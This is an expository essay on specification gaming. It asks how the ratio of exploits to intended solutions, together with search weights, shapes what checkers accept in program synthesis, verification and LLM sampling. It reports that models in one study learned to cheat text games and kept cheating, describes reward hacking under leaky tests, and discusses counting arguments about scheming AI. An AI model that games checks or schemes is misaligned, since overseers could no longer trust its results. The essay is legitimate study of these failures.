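# How the ratio of unintended to intended solutions shapes the exploitation of specifications

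## Specifications that accept more than their authors meant

A specification is a written condition that a solution must meet, such as a logical formula about a program's inputs and outputs, a theorem statement in a proof language, or a suite of tests. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed solution, or candidate, against the specification. Engineers and mathematicians write specifications so that a machine can do the checking. Increasingly, a repair tool or language model also produces the candidates, continuing until one passes.

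This arrangement depends on the specification matching its author's intention. When the specification is looser than the intention, the checker accepts solutions the author would have rejected, and a search run against the checker may return one of them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an overview of the problem in artificial agents, reports a collection of around 60 cases. In one, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which also raised that face.

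Cases like this show that a search can find an unwanted solution, but not how often it will, or whether a more powerful search will do so more often. One possible answer is that what a search finds depends on the proportion of accepted solutions that are unwanted. Stating this precisely requires a few definitions, which one small example can explain.

### A sort that returns nothing

Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list of numbers, and the only condition they write down is that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. In *claimcheck*, a study of how well formal specifications match the plain-language requests behind them, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can meet this condition by ignoring its input and returning an empty list. An empty list has no numbers that could be out of order. The person who wrote the condition forgot to require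 that the output contain the same elements as the input.

In verification languages such as Dafny, a specification has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. A verifier tries to prove that the program meets the postcondition on every input that the precondition allows. In the notation of *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026), Q(x, y) is the postcondition on input x and output y, and the specification admits, for each x, the set of outputs A(x) = {y : Q(x, y)}. If the postcondition requires only that the output be ordered, A([3, 1, 2]) contains [1, 2, 3], but also [], [7], [1, 1, 1] and every other ordered list. Adding the clause that y must be a permutation of x leaves only [1, 2, 3]. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, had AI agents prove that the specification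 of a verified insertion sort, which has both clauses, admits only [1, 2, 3] for this input.

The verifier is correct to pass the empty list, because the output is in order on every input. The flaw is in the specification, and a better verifier would not fix it, because a verifier works from the formula and has no access to the request "sort this list". Amster and colleagues' benchmark contains 182 Dafny contracts that do not match their plain-language descriptions, and all 182 verify. The makers of the underlying collection required every defective entry to verify, so the figure doesn't measure how common such mismatches are, but it does show that a successful proof does not reveal them.

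Something very close to the empty-list sort has happened in practice. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs. One task, written in the proof language Lean, was meant to specify a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its specification did include a clause about the elements, which says that x belongs to the result exactly when x belongs to the input and occurs once in the result. The clause was presumably meant to require both that the result and the input have the same members and that no member repeats, but it requires much less. If the result is empty, no x belongs to it or occurs once in it, so both sides of the clause are false and the clause holds. A model returned the empty list with a short proof, and the proof checker accepted it. Any sorted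 selection from the input's distinct values would also pass. For a sample input with six distinct values, given in a comment in the task file, the specification admits 64 outputs, only one of which was intended.

With the empty list, the checker works correctly and the assumptions hold, which distinguishes this failure from two related ones. A candidate can disable the checker, for instance with a command that makes it accept a statement without proof; Bursuc and colleagues screened for such tricks. A proof can also rest on an assumption that is false in practice. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of binary search, which people proved correct for unbounded integers and then ran on machines whose integers overflow.

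### Intended solutions and exploits

A search space is the set of all candidates that a search could propose. *Modelling Program Spaces in Program Synthesis with Constraints* (2025) treats the search space and the specification as the two inputs to any program-synthesis task. A grammar usually defines the search space by listing the permitted constructs and how they combine. The satisfying set is every candidate in the search space that meets the specification. For the order-only sort, this set includes insertion sort, merge sort, the program that always returns an empty list, and the program that always returns [1, 2, 3].

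The intended solutions are the members of the satisfying set that do what the author wanted. The other members are exploits, whatever the solver's motive. In the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues, the models normally worked from the formal text without a plain-language description, and the paper describes some trivial answers to weak specifications as correct, which they were relative to those specifications.

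Knowing that a specification allows more than one behaviour is not enough to tell whether it can be exploited. Silva and colleagues can detect this property reliably. They call a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it yet disagree on some permitted input, and they certified 3,323 of 3,910 Dafny specifications as weak. But a weak specification may be exactly right. If the task is to return any one element of a list, the specification should allow several outputs. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues with machine-checked proofs, set an agent to write programs that would break a specification. One program that got past the verifier also passed the task's hidden tests and turned out to be a legitimate alternative to the reference program. Conversely, Silva and colleagues found a specification that allowed only one behaviour, but the wrong one, so every program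 that satisfied it was an exploit.

The most permissive specifications exclude nothing. *VerusEval* (2026), which assesses specifications that language models write for the Rust-based language Verus, notes that any program satisfies a postcondition that is always true, so the satisfying set is the whole search space. Most gaps in verified software are narrower. Swamy and Lahiri examined agent-written, verified versions of 52 textbook algorithms and found interesting gaps in the specifications of eight. The specification for inserting into a hash table allowed an implementation that reports failure every time, even when the table has room. The specification for Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of links connecting a network, constrained little beyond array shapes and a few boundary values.

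Crude exploits are often enough to expose a gap in a specification. Silva and colleagues replaced entire program bodies with a stub that returns default values, and the stub alone exposed 68.7% of a sample of 431 weak specifications. The sample came from a collection whose makers had asked a language model for a deliberately weak specification of each problem, so specifications that people write for real use may fail less easily.

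A test suite fixes a program's output on a finite list of inputs and leaves it open everywhere else. If the only test for a sorting function checks that [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3], a program that always returns [1, 2, 3] passes. Bursuc and colleagues kept unit tests away from their models because a model given the tests can easily write something that passes them all.

A specification can accept an exploit for years without anyone proposing it. Silva and colleagues recount that the specification for IronFleet, a verified distributed system, did not require each client request to take effect exactly once, though the developers' code guaranteed it. Fonseca and colleagues later wrote a small patch that turned off the removal of duplicate requests, and the broken system still passed verification.

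### Search, and five ways to strengthen it

A search is a procedure that proposes candidates, runs the checker on them and keeps those that pass. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) explains that checking a candidate takes little compute, but the number of programs grows exponentially with their size, so success within any realistic budget depends on which programs the search tries first. Some searches enumerate programs from the smallest up. Others, as described in the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), alternate between a generator and a verifier. When a candidate is wrong, the verifier returns an input on which it fails, and the generator's next proposal must handle that input. With the order-only specification, this loop would stop at a program that always returns the empty list, because no input makes that program fail. Language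 models also search, by sampling a program, reading the error messages and trying again.

Different search procedures can return different members of the same satisfying set. The search weight of a candidate is the probability that a given search procedure proposes it, and the first hit is the first candidate that the checker accepts. Enumeration by size reaches "return the empty list" well before any real sorting routine, but a language model trained on thousands of sorting routines may well write a real one first.

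"Stronger search" can mean any of five things.

1. The search makes more attempts. Bursuc and colleagues allowed each model five tries at most tasks and ten on one difficult set.
2. The search space grows. The tree of possible programs is usually infinite, so synthesizers cap the size or depth of a program, and raising the cap lets in candidates that no earlier run could have proposed.
3. The proposals get better. The Narcissus synthesizer takes a handful of drafts from a language model as a guide to which constructs belong where. It solved 40% of a set of abstract visual puzzles, against 13% for the drafts alone.
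4. Training uses the checker's verdicts. In reinforcement learning a model earns reward for candidates that pass, which is supposed to make it propose more like them. Wrong programs can earn the reward as well: in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), false positives made up 8.82% of the rewarded attempts under a leaky test suite, and an audit confirmed that close to half of what the suite paid for false positives went to code that was wrong.
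5. Selection by score becomes harsher. This applies where candidates receive a grade rather than a bare pass or fail. The genetic search in *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) counts the test inputs on which a program meets the specification, and prefers programs with high counts when it picks parents for the next generation. Keeping only the very best would be harder selection.

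None of these alters the specification. A larger search space adds candidates that satisfy it, but the checker's result for every old candidate stays the same.

Krakovna and colleagues wrote that if a specification is even slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. But a program that returns an empty list is about as simple as a program can be, and a weak search could find it long before a working sort. A stronger algorithm might therefore find exploits in one setting and search beyond them to the intended solution in another, and a rule that predicts which will happen would be useful.

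### The claim in four steps

The division of the satisfying set is a candidate for that rule. As an argument, it runs:

1. The specification accepts exploits as well as intended solutions.
2. A search returns accepted candidates according to its search weights.
3. More search changes what the search reaches, not what the checker accepts.
4. So the division of the satisfying set between intended solutions and exploits governs what a stronger search reveals.

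For the order-only sort, programs that output some ordered list without sorting the input probably far outnumber programs that sort it. If so, the argument implies that a stronger search should find mostly exploits. One can express the prevalence of exploits as their share of all satisfying solutions or as the ratio of exploits to intended solutions, so a ratio of 3 to 1 is a share of 75%. Both measures require deciding what counts as one solution, and a search can find more exploits without exploits making up a larger share of the solutions it finds.

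Evidence from program repair, code generation, coding agents and machine-checked mathematics will test each premise in turn. The inference from the premises to the conclusion needs testing too. The conclusion is about how many solutions of each kind exist, but a search proposes solutions according to the weights it gives them, so it could propose a single exploit before any of a million intended solutions. The argument holds only if the weight a search gives each kind of solution at least roughly tracks how many of that kind there are.

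## What is counted when the two kinds of solution are compared

Suppose a search returns two programs that both ignore their input and output an empty list, one with a comment at the top and one without. If a solution is a program text, these are two exploits. If a solution is a behaviour, they are one, since they do the same thing on every input. Someone interested in a particular search might ignore both counts and ask how often that search would propose either text. A specification therefore has no exploit share until someone chooses the unit, and for a single specification the answer can range from 0% to nearly 100%. (Theorem statements escape the problem, because every proof of a wrong statement is an exploit in any unit.)

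### One test suite, several ratios

An engineer wants a function that computes the AND of two bits, a and b, returning 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The test suite covers the inputs 00, 01 and 10, where the right answer is always 0, but omits 11.

A behaviour is a table of outputs, one for each input. The tests fix three of the four entries, so two behaviours pass. One is AND, and the other is the constant 0, which is an exploit. The ratio counted in behaviours is 1 to 1, and the exploit share is 50%.

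But a search generates texts. Let the search space be all expressions that join n leaves with AND, where each leaf is a, b or the constant 0. There are 3^n strings of leaves. Any 0 makes the whole expression 0, and 2^n strings contain no 0, so 3^n − 2^n strings compute the constant 0. Of the 2^n strings without a 0, the one made only of a's fails the test on 10, and the one made only of b's fails on 01. The other 2^n − 2 strings contain both letters and compute AND.

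Seven expressions with two leaves pass the tests. Two are intended, "a AND b" and "b AND a", and the other five are exploits that contain a 0. The exploit share is therefore 5/7, or 71%, and it rises as the expressions get longer. If the engineer removes the leaf 0 from the language, the share falls to zero even though the tests are as loose as before, because nobody can write the exploit any more.

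So far every text has counted equally. Suppose instead that a proposer picks each leaf independently at random. If it picks a, b and 0 with probability one third each, all two-leaf strings are equally likely and the exploit share stays at 71%. If it picks 0 only 1% of the time, and a and b 49.5% each, a two-leaf proposal contains a 0 with probability 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, and one a and one b with probability 2 × 0.495² ≈ 0.490. The exploit share of accepted proposals falls to 0.0199 / (0.0199 + 0.490), or about 4%, although all five exploit texts are still in the search space.

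| What is counted | Exploits | Intended | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Texts with two leaves | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Texts with three leaves | 19 | 6 | 76% |
| Texts with five leaves | 211 | 30 | 88% |
| Texts with two leaves, no leaf 0 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Two-leaf texts by search weight, 0 picked 1% of the time | 0.0199 | 0.490 | 4% |

The constant 0 has a high share of the text counts because a single 0 makes the whole expression 0, whatever the other leaves are, whereas an expression for AND must avoid 0 at every leaf. This advantage depends on the language. In a different language, each leaf could be either 0 or a symbol c that stands for "a AND b", with the leaves joined by OR. An expression with n leaves would then compute the constant 0 only if every leaf were 0, which gives one exploit against 2^n − 1 intended texts. The exploit share is 25% with two leaves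 and about 3% with five, so it now falls as expressions get longer, even though the tests and the two passing behaviours are the same.

If a search draws candidates independently until one passes, the weighted share is the probability that the first hit is an exploit. It helps to split the odds into two factors:

odds of an exploit = (exploits ÷ intended solutions) × (average weight of an exploit ÷ average weight of an intended solution)

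For the two-leaf expressions with 0 at 1%, the first factor, which is all a plain count gives, is 2.5, and the second is about 0.016. Multiplying them gives odds of about 0.04 to 1.

### Satisfying sets without end

If expressions can be any length, infinitely many compute the constant 0 and infinitely many compute AND. One could pair them off with none left over, so the ratio of the two counts is undefined.

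One method is to cap the length of expressions and track the exploit share as the cap rises. In the first language the share approaches 100%, because each extra leaf roughly triples the number of exploits but doubles the number of intended texts. Another is to give every expression a weight so that the weights sum to 1. Suppose a proposer picks each leaf with equal probability and tosses a fair coin after each one to decide whether to stop. It produces the constant 0 with probability 1/2 and AND with probability 1/10, and fails the tests the rest of the time. Exploits are therefore 5/6, or 83%, of the expressions that pass. Both methods are reasonable, and they disagree because the coin puts most of the weight on short expressions.

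Linear temporal logic is a language for specifying systems that run indefinitely, with conditions such as "every request eventually gets a response". A solution to such a formula is an infinite sequence of states, and most useful formulas have infinitely many solutions. *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic* (2014) studies bounded counts, either of sequences of a given length or of branching trees of a given height. The choice affects both the count and the time needed to compute it. The counting algorithms take time doubly exponential in the formula's length for sequences and triply exponential for trees.

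*The Density of Linear-time Properties* (2018) defines a property's density as the fraction of lassos of length n that satisfy it, where a lasso is a run of states that ends in a loop repeated forever. In a system with one light that is on or off in each state, "the light is always on" holds for 1 lasso in 2^n, and "the light is on at least once" fails for 1 in 2^n. Both densities are 50% at n = 1, but at n = 10 they are about 0.1% and 99.9%. Density therefore depends on n, and two specifications that look equally permissive at one length can have very different densities at another.

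Engineers more often compare specifications by implication, calling one weaker than another if everything that satisfies the second also satisfies the first. Implication cannot rank two specifications when neither implies the other. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, knew of only one measure for such pairs, entropy, which measures how fast the number of satisfying sequences grows with their length. They found it too coarse for GR(1), a class of formulas used to generate controllers automatically, and proposed a finer measure based on Hausdorff dimension, a notion of size that can distinguish some infinite sets that counting cannot.

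All of these measure how much a specification permits. To calculate the share of permitted solutions that are exploits, we also need to know which ones the author intended, and anyone who could define those with a formula would have used it as the specification.

### Tests of how tight a specification is

Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every valid input, and weak otherwise. Their tool DafnyCert certifies that a specification is weak without counting solutions, by producing a second verified implementation and a valid input on which it disagrees with the original. One method in their data computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. DafnyCert replaced the method's body with "return 0", and the new version verified. For a ladder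 whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. The AND tests are weak in the same sense, because AND and the constant 0 both pass them but give different outputs on the input 11.

Such a certificate is solid evidence, and it is often needed. In benchmark files with a single method, a language model had labelled 359 specifications strong, but DafnyCert certified 252 of them as weak. A certificate shows only that a second behaviour exists, however, not how many others there are.

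*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a vast number of unintended solutions. The Java method changeCase swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a contract for the method, and the verifier confirmed that the method satisfies the contract. But the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so turning "a" into "Q" is allowed, and for any other permitted input the result can be any character. The precondition, by contrast, is too strict, because it excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly.

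This contract's precondition permits 58 characters. For each of the 26 lowercase letters the postcondition allows 26 results, and for each of the other 32 characters it allows all 65,536 values of a Java character. The contract therefore allows 26^26 × 65,536^32, or about 8 × 10^190, behaviours, of which one is intended. Counted in behaviours, the exploit share is 100% to well over a hundred decimal places. This figure measures how much the contract permits, but it is a poor guide to what a search would return, because nearly all of those exploits are arbitrary lookup tables that few searches would generate.

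Tests that sample wrong answers give more moderate numbers. A mutation score is the fraction of slightly altered versions of a correct program that the specification rejects. For changeCase, a mutation tool made 33 such versions. Misu and colleagues report a score of 0.36 for the contract above, 0.09 for an empty contract and 0.94 for an exact one. The exact contract scores below 1 because two of the altered versions behave the same as the original. The mutation score is also a weighted count, with all the weight on programs a small edit away from a correct one.

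Spec-Harness alters outputs instead of code. For each known correct pair of input and output, it generates up to five wrong outputs (for an integer, the right answer plus or minus 1 or 2, or zero) and uses the verifier to try to prove that the contract rejects them. The postcondition's completeness is the fraction of wrong outputs it rejects, and its correctness is the fraction of correct outputs it accepts. Two more scores measure the precondition in the same way, using inputs the method handles and inputs on which it fails. Of 14,934 specifications that had passed a verifier, 65.2% scored at least 0.75 on postcondition correctness, 40.1% on completeness, and 35.6% on both.

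The AND tests would meet that threshold. Over the four possible inputs, they accept every correct output and reject three of the four wrong ones, for scores of 1 and 0.75. The tests look adequate by this measure, yet 71% of the two-leaf texts that pass them are exploits. The 0.75 and the 71% are both correct because the first is a share of wrong outputs and the second is a share of passing programs.

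A set of output tests can also miss the precondition completely. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, built a specification whose postcondition accepts every correct output in the tests and rejects every incorrect one, but whose precondition accepts none of the inputs the task requires. When a precondition admits no input, any program satisfies the contract, because there is no input on which it could fail. The postcondition then lets through 0% of wrong outputs, while almost every program in the search space is an exploit. Real tools also produce such preconditions. Houdini, which builds contracts by filling in templates and deleting whatever the verifier refutes, had the highest verification rate of any method that Misu and colleagues tested, but in 90.7% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input.

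### Freedom the author meant to leave

Some tasks deliberately leave a choice, such as returning any one element of a list. A weak specification of such a task need not admit any exploits, and a strong one would reject good programs. Silva and colleagues therefore treat strength as a property of the specification alone. A certificate of weakness shows a mismatch with the task only when the task has a single right behaviour. Cavezza and colleagues even treat weakness as the goal. The engineer in their work wants the weakest assumptions about the environment under which a controller can still do its job, because a controller that relies on weaker assumptions works in more environments.

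Counting behaviours can also mislead when the author would accept more than one output for an input. Say a specification allows ten outputs on each of 100 inputs, and the author would accept nine of the ten. Counted in outputs, 10% of what the specification allows is unwanted. But a program is an intended solution only if its output is acceptable on every input, which is true of only 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, of the behaviours. Counted in behaviours, the exploit share is therefore 99.997%. With enough inputs, even a small fraction of unwanted outputs on each brings this share close to 100%, so a very high share is normal for an imperfect specification and can't be used to predict whether a search will go wrong.

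### When a larger class is no likelier

The sharpest dispute over this kind of inference is about trained AI systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training could produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument that it could is a counting argument. A model that performs well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal, such as one close to what the training rewards. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well now would serve most of them. So there are "more" schemers than other models among those that earn high reward, and training should be expected to produce one. Here high reward corresponds to the specification, and schemers correspond to exploits.

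Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. It assumes that stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, is about equally likely to arrive at each individual model. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner by counting restaurants. A city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well have eaten at a Mexican restaurant. Training can also overcome a huge ratio in relatively few steps. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like, and each training step could halve the set of goals still in play. A hundred extra steps, a small number in a large training run, would cancel the ratio.

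Carlsmith does give weight to a looser argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so without a reason why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this "hazy" version is informal and unprincipled, but in *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)* he traces a fairly large part of the overall case for expecting schemers to some version of the counting argument. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods.

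Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function that gets the 992 training problems right can give any of the possible sums for each of the other problems, so there are 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) such functions, a number with more than 430 million digits. The fraction of them that get even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the trained networks generalise to unseen problems. Wider networks usually generalise better, even though they can represent more of the functions that fail on unseen problems.

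Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks had near-perfect accuracy on the training data but less than 53% on the test data, where guessing gives 50%. Many of them were close, in parameter space, to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. So a search can return a good solution even when it is surrounded by bad ones that fit the training data just as well. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, and it applies to specifications as much as to networks.

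Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability when one has no reason to favour any of them. What the rule implies depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a probability of 50%. If the outcomes are all the orientations in which a die could come to rest, the rule implies that dice will often stop balanced on a corner. A forum post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is undefined until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random within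 the circle.

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objects that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count programs. If some data points lie on a line, there may be only one function that continues the line, but a huge number of programs compute it, because comments or dead code can be added to the shortest one. Another commenter makes the same point using memory. If a network has one megabyte and memorising the training data takes half of it, the other half can hold anything. A short general rule leaves nearly the whole megabyte free, and so corresponds to far more networks. This is the same effect that favoured the constant 0 among the AND expressions, but here it favours the intended solution.

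Belrose answers that this gives short programs exponentially more weight, which is a substantive assumption about what is likely rather than indifference. Hubinger replies that the weighting follows from indifference about bits. If a machine reads its program from a tape of fair coin tosses, a given program of L bits appears at the start of a fraction 2^−L of all tapes, so shorter programs come up more often. The coin tosses do treat 0 and 1 equally, but choosing to be indifferent about the bits of a program, rather than about functions or goals, already determines most of the answer. It is also unclear whether random tapes resemble the training of real networks. Hubinger used them as a simple framework for showing an error, and Belrose sees no reason to expect the reasoning to carry over.

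A commenter on the Bertrand post defends counting differently, arguing that almost any weighting of possible AI goals would leave friendly ones a tiny fraction unless someone deliberately built a preference for them into the weights. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments and responds with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, yet evolution gives such animals legs because legs are useful. The author still accepts that counts are some evidence, but thinks they are weaker evidence the further they are from the process that produces the result.

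That seems closer to the truth than "no evidence", because if Bob's tastes are unknown, ten Chinese restaurants to one Mexican is a reason to lean towards Chinese. The argument fails at larger numbers because the search weights of all candidates sum to 1. A class with 10^190 members has an average weight of at most 10^−190 per member, however much the search favours it. Adding members to a class therefore need not add any weight to it, and the second factor in the odds can shrink as fast as the first one grows. Predicting from a count requires some knowledge of how the search distributes its proposals.

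For program specifications, one can often find out how the search weights solutions. If a synthesizer draws programs from a grammar, the probabilities can be read from the grammar, as with the 1% for the leaf 0. For a language model, one can sample a thousand programs, keep those that pass the checker and count the exploits among them. This estimates the weighted share directly, without assuming indifference, but only for that model, prompt and settings. It also misses rare exploits. An exploit with a search weight of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in a thousand samples, but a search that made ten million attempts would propose it about ten times.

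## More exploits, or a larger share of exploits

A search that makes ten million attempts instead of a thousand will propose both rare exploits and intended solutions ten thousand times as often. It finds more exploits, but an accepted solution picked at random from its output is no more likely to be an exploit.

### Extra attempts on one task

Suppose a search makes n independent attempts at one task. Each attempt yields an exploit with probability u and an intended solution with probability i, and the checker rejects everything else. The expected number of exploits is nu. The chance that all n attempts avoid an exploit is (1 − u)^n, so the chance of finding at least one is

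1 − (1 − u)^n.

The expected number of accepted solutions is n(u + i). Exploits make up nu of these, and the n cancels, leaving a share of

u / (u + i).

With u = 0.001 and i = 0.01, ten attempts produce 0.01 exploits on average and have a 1% chance of producing any. A thousand attempts produce one exploit on average and have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The share is 1 in 11, or 9%, in both cases.

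Many searches stop as soon as the checker accepts something. The user then receives an exploit with probability

[u / (u + i)] × [1 − (1 − u − i)^n],

which is the share multiplied by the chance that anything passes within n attempts. In the example this comes to just under 1% with ten attempts and 9% with a thousand, and it can go no higher. A search that keeps everything it finds, on the other hand, will almost certainly have an exploit in its collection after 10,000 attempts.

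*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the matching formula for the chance of returning a correct solution. That chance rises with n towards a ceiling of i / (u + i). The paper also proves that false acceptances lower the chance of success by at most n × u. This limit is one percentage point for ten attempts in the example, so a loose checker can look harmless in a small trial.

These formulas hold only if attempts are independent, and an agent's attempts are not independent when it remembers earlier ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of text games, with the record of earlier games still in view. The models often needed several games to discover a way to cheat, and after the first time they almost always cheated again. Their search weights changed during the series, so the share of exploits could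 grow with the number of games.

Even without such a trend, clustering lowers the chance of at least one exploit without changing the expected number. Suppose 1% of attempts are exploits on average, but attempts come in sessions of 100, and each session contains either only exploits or none. Ten sessions contain ten exploits on average, but the chance that they contain any is only about 10%. A thousand independent attempts at the same rate would almost always produce at least one.

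### How a share can rise while the search stays the same

On a single task, the share of accepted draws that are exploits stays fixed. But people often report a different share, and two ordinary ways of counting can make that share rise with the number of attempts even when the search weights stay the same.

Dropping duplicates can raise the share of exploits as a search runs longer. A solution with search weight w turns up at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − w)^n, so common solutions appear early and then only repeat, while new rare ones keep appearing. If a task has 10 intended solutions with a weight of 0.01 each and 1,000 exploits with a weight of 0.0001 each, both groups have a total weight of 0.1, so half of all accepted draws are exploits, however long the search runs. After 100 draws, the search has found about 6 different intended solutions and 10 different exploits,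 so exploits make up 61% of the distinct solutions found. After 10,000 draws, it has found all 10 intended solutions and about 632 exploits, which raises the exploits' share to 98%.

In the limit the search finds everything, and exploits make up 1,000 of the 1,010 distinct finds. Their share of distinct finds therefore starts at the weighted share and ends at their share of the satisfying set. For someone who looks through a list of different solutions, the division of the satisfying set does govern what a longer search reveals, as the four-step argument claimed. But the share of exploits can also fall. With 10 common exploits and 1,000 rare intended solutions, it would fall from 50% to 39% and then to 2%. Someone who takes one accepted draw faces a 50% risk of an exploit throughout.

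The other way is to pool tasks. On task A, an attempt yields an intended solution with probability 0.5 and an exploit with probability 0.01. Task B is hard and has a poor checker, so its probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001. After one attempt at each, nearly all accepted solutions come from task A, and 2% of accepted solutions are exploits. If the search instead makes up to 10,000 attempts at each task, stopping at the first accepted solution, both tasks almost certainly end with one. Task A's is an exploit with probability 2% and task B's with probability 91%, so the pooled share is 46%.

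Stopping at the first hit matters because it gives each task one entry in the results. If the search made all 10,000 attempts at both tasks and kept every accepted solution, task A would contribute about 5,100 and task B about 11, and the pooled share would stay at 2%.

| Measure | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one exploit (u = 0.001) | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
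| Share of accepted draws (u = 0.001, i = 0.01) | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Share of distinct finds (10 common intended solutions, 1,000 rare exploits) | 50% | 61% | 98% |
| Share of first hits, tasks A and B pooled | 2% | 10% | 46% |

Pooling also distorts ordinary success curves. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same per-task formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k for k attempts with success rate p. On any single task, the chance of failing every time shrinks exponentially with k. The average over a benchmark shrinks much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough tasks have tiny success rates. Iyengar gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which solves a competition mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never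 solves 44 of the 128 problems. Averaging u and i over tasks before applying the formulas would cause the same kind of error.

### Resampling against incomplete tests

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled language models up to 10,000 times per problem. They measured coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one sample solves, and found that it kept growing as the number of samples increased over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. They argued that when solutions can be checked automatically, these gains translate directly into better performance. If the checker is a test suite, though, coverage also counts exploits that pass the tests.

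In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured how much this matters. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with a few tests per problem, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests. They used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests as a proxy for what the problem's author wanted. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They treated every program that passed the extended tests as correct, so if those tests still have gaps, the true share of exploits would be higher than the measured one.

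The exploits were mostly mistakes that the short test suites missed. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B picked out the positive numbers but also converted them to integers, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other programs mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Their central quantity is the probability that a program is correct given that it passes the original tests, which is one minus the exploit share. This is the highest accuracy that resampling can reach, and it was lower for weaker models. If a weak model's limit is below the accuracy of a strong model's single attempt, no amount of resampling will close the gap. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, which were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128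 of 321 MBPP+ problems, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

The exploit share also rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues call this surprising at first, since each sample is independent of the earlier ones, and attribute it to the pooling effect. Problem difficulty was strongly bimodal. The easy problems got a passing solution within a few attempts and dropped out, leaving the hard ones, which were more prone to exploits.

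They built a small model of this, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy problems make up 58% of the set. The language model solves easy problems on 87% of attempts and hard ones on 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A passing program is therefore an exploit with probability 4% on an easy problem and 63% on a hard one. If the first attempt passes, the chance that it is an exploit is 16%. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance is 42%, because the earlier failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. If it comes on the third, the chance is 58%. Over the whole set, the exploit share of returned programs rises from 16% with one attempt to 28% with an unlimited number.

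Stroebl and colleagues then penalized exploits. For each budget K of up to 200 attempts, they took the first program that passed, gave 1 point if it was correct, and deducted a fixed penalty if it was an exploit. If nothing passed, the score was 0. They repeated this over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. Even though the score did not count computation, the best budget was often small. With a penalty of 4, it was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested.

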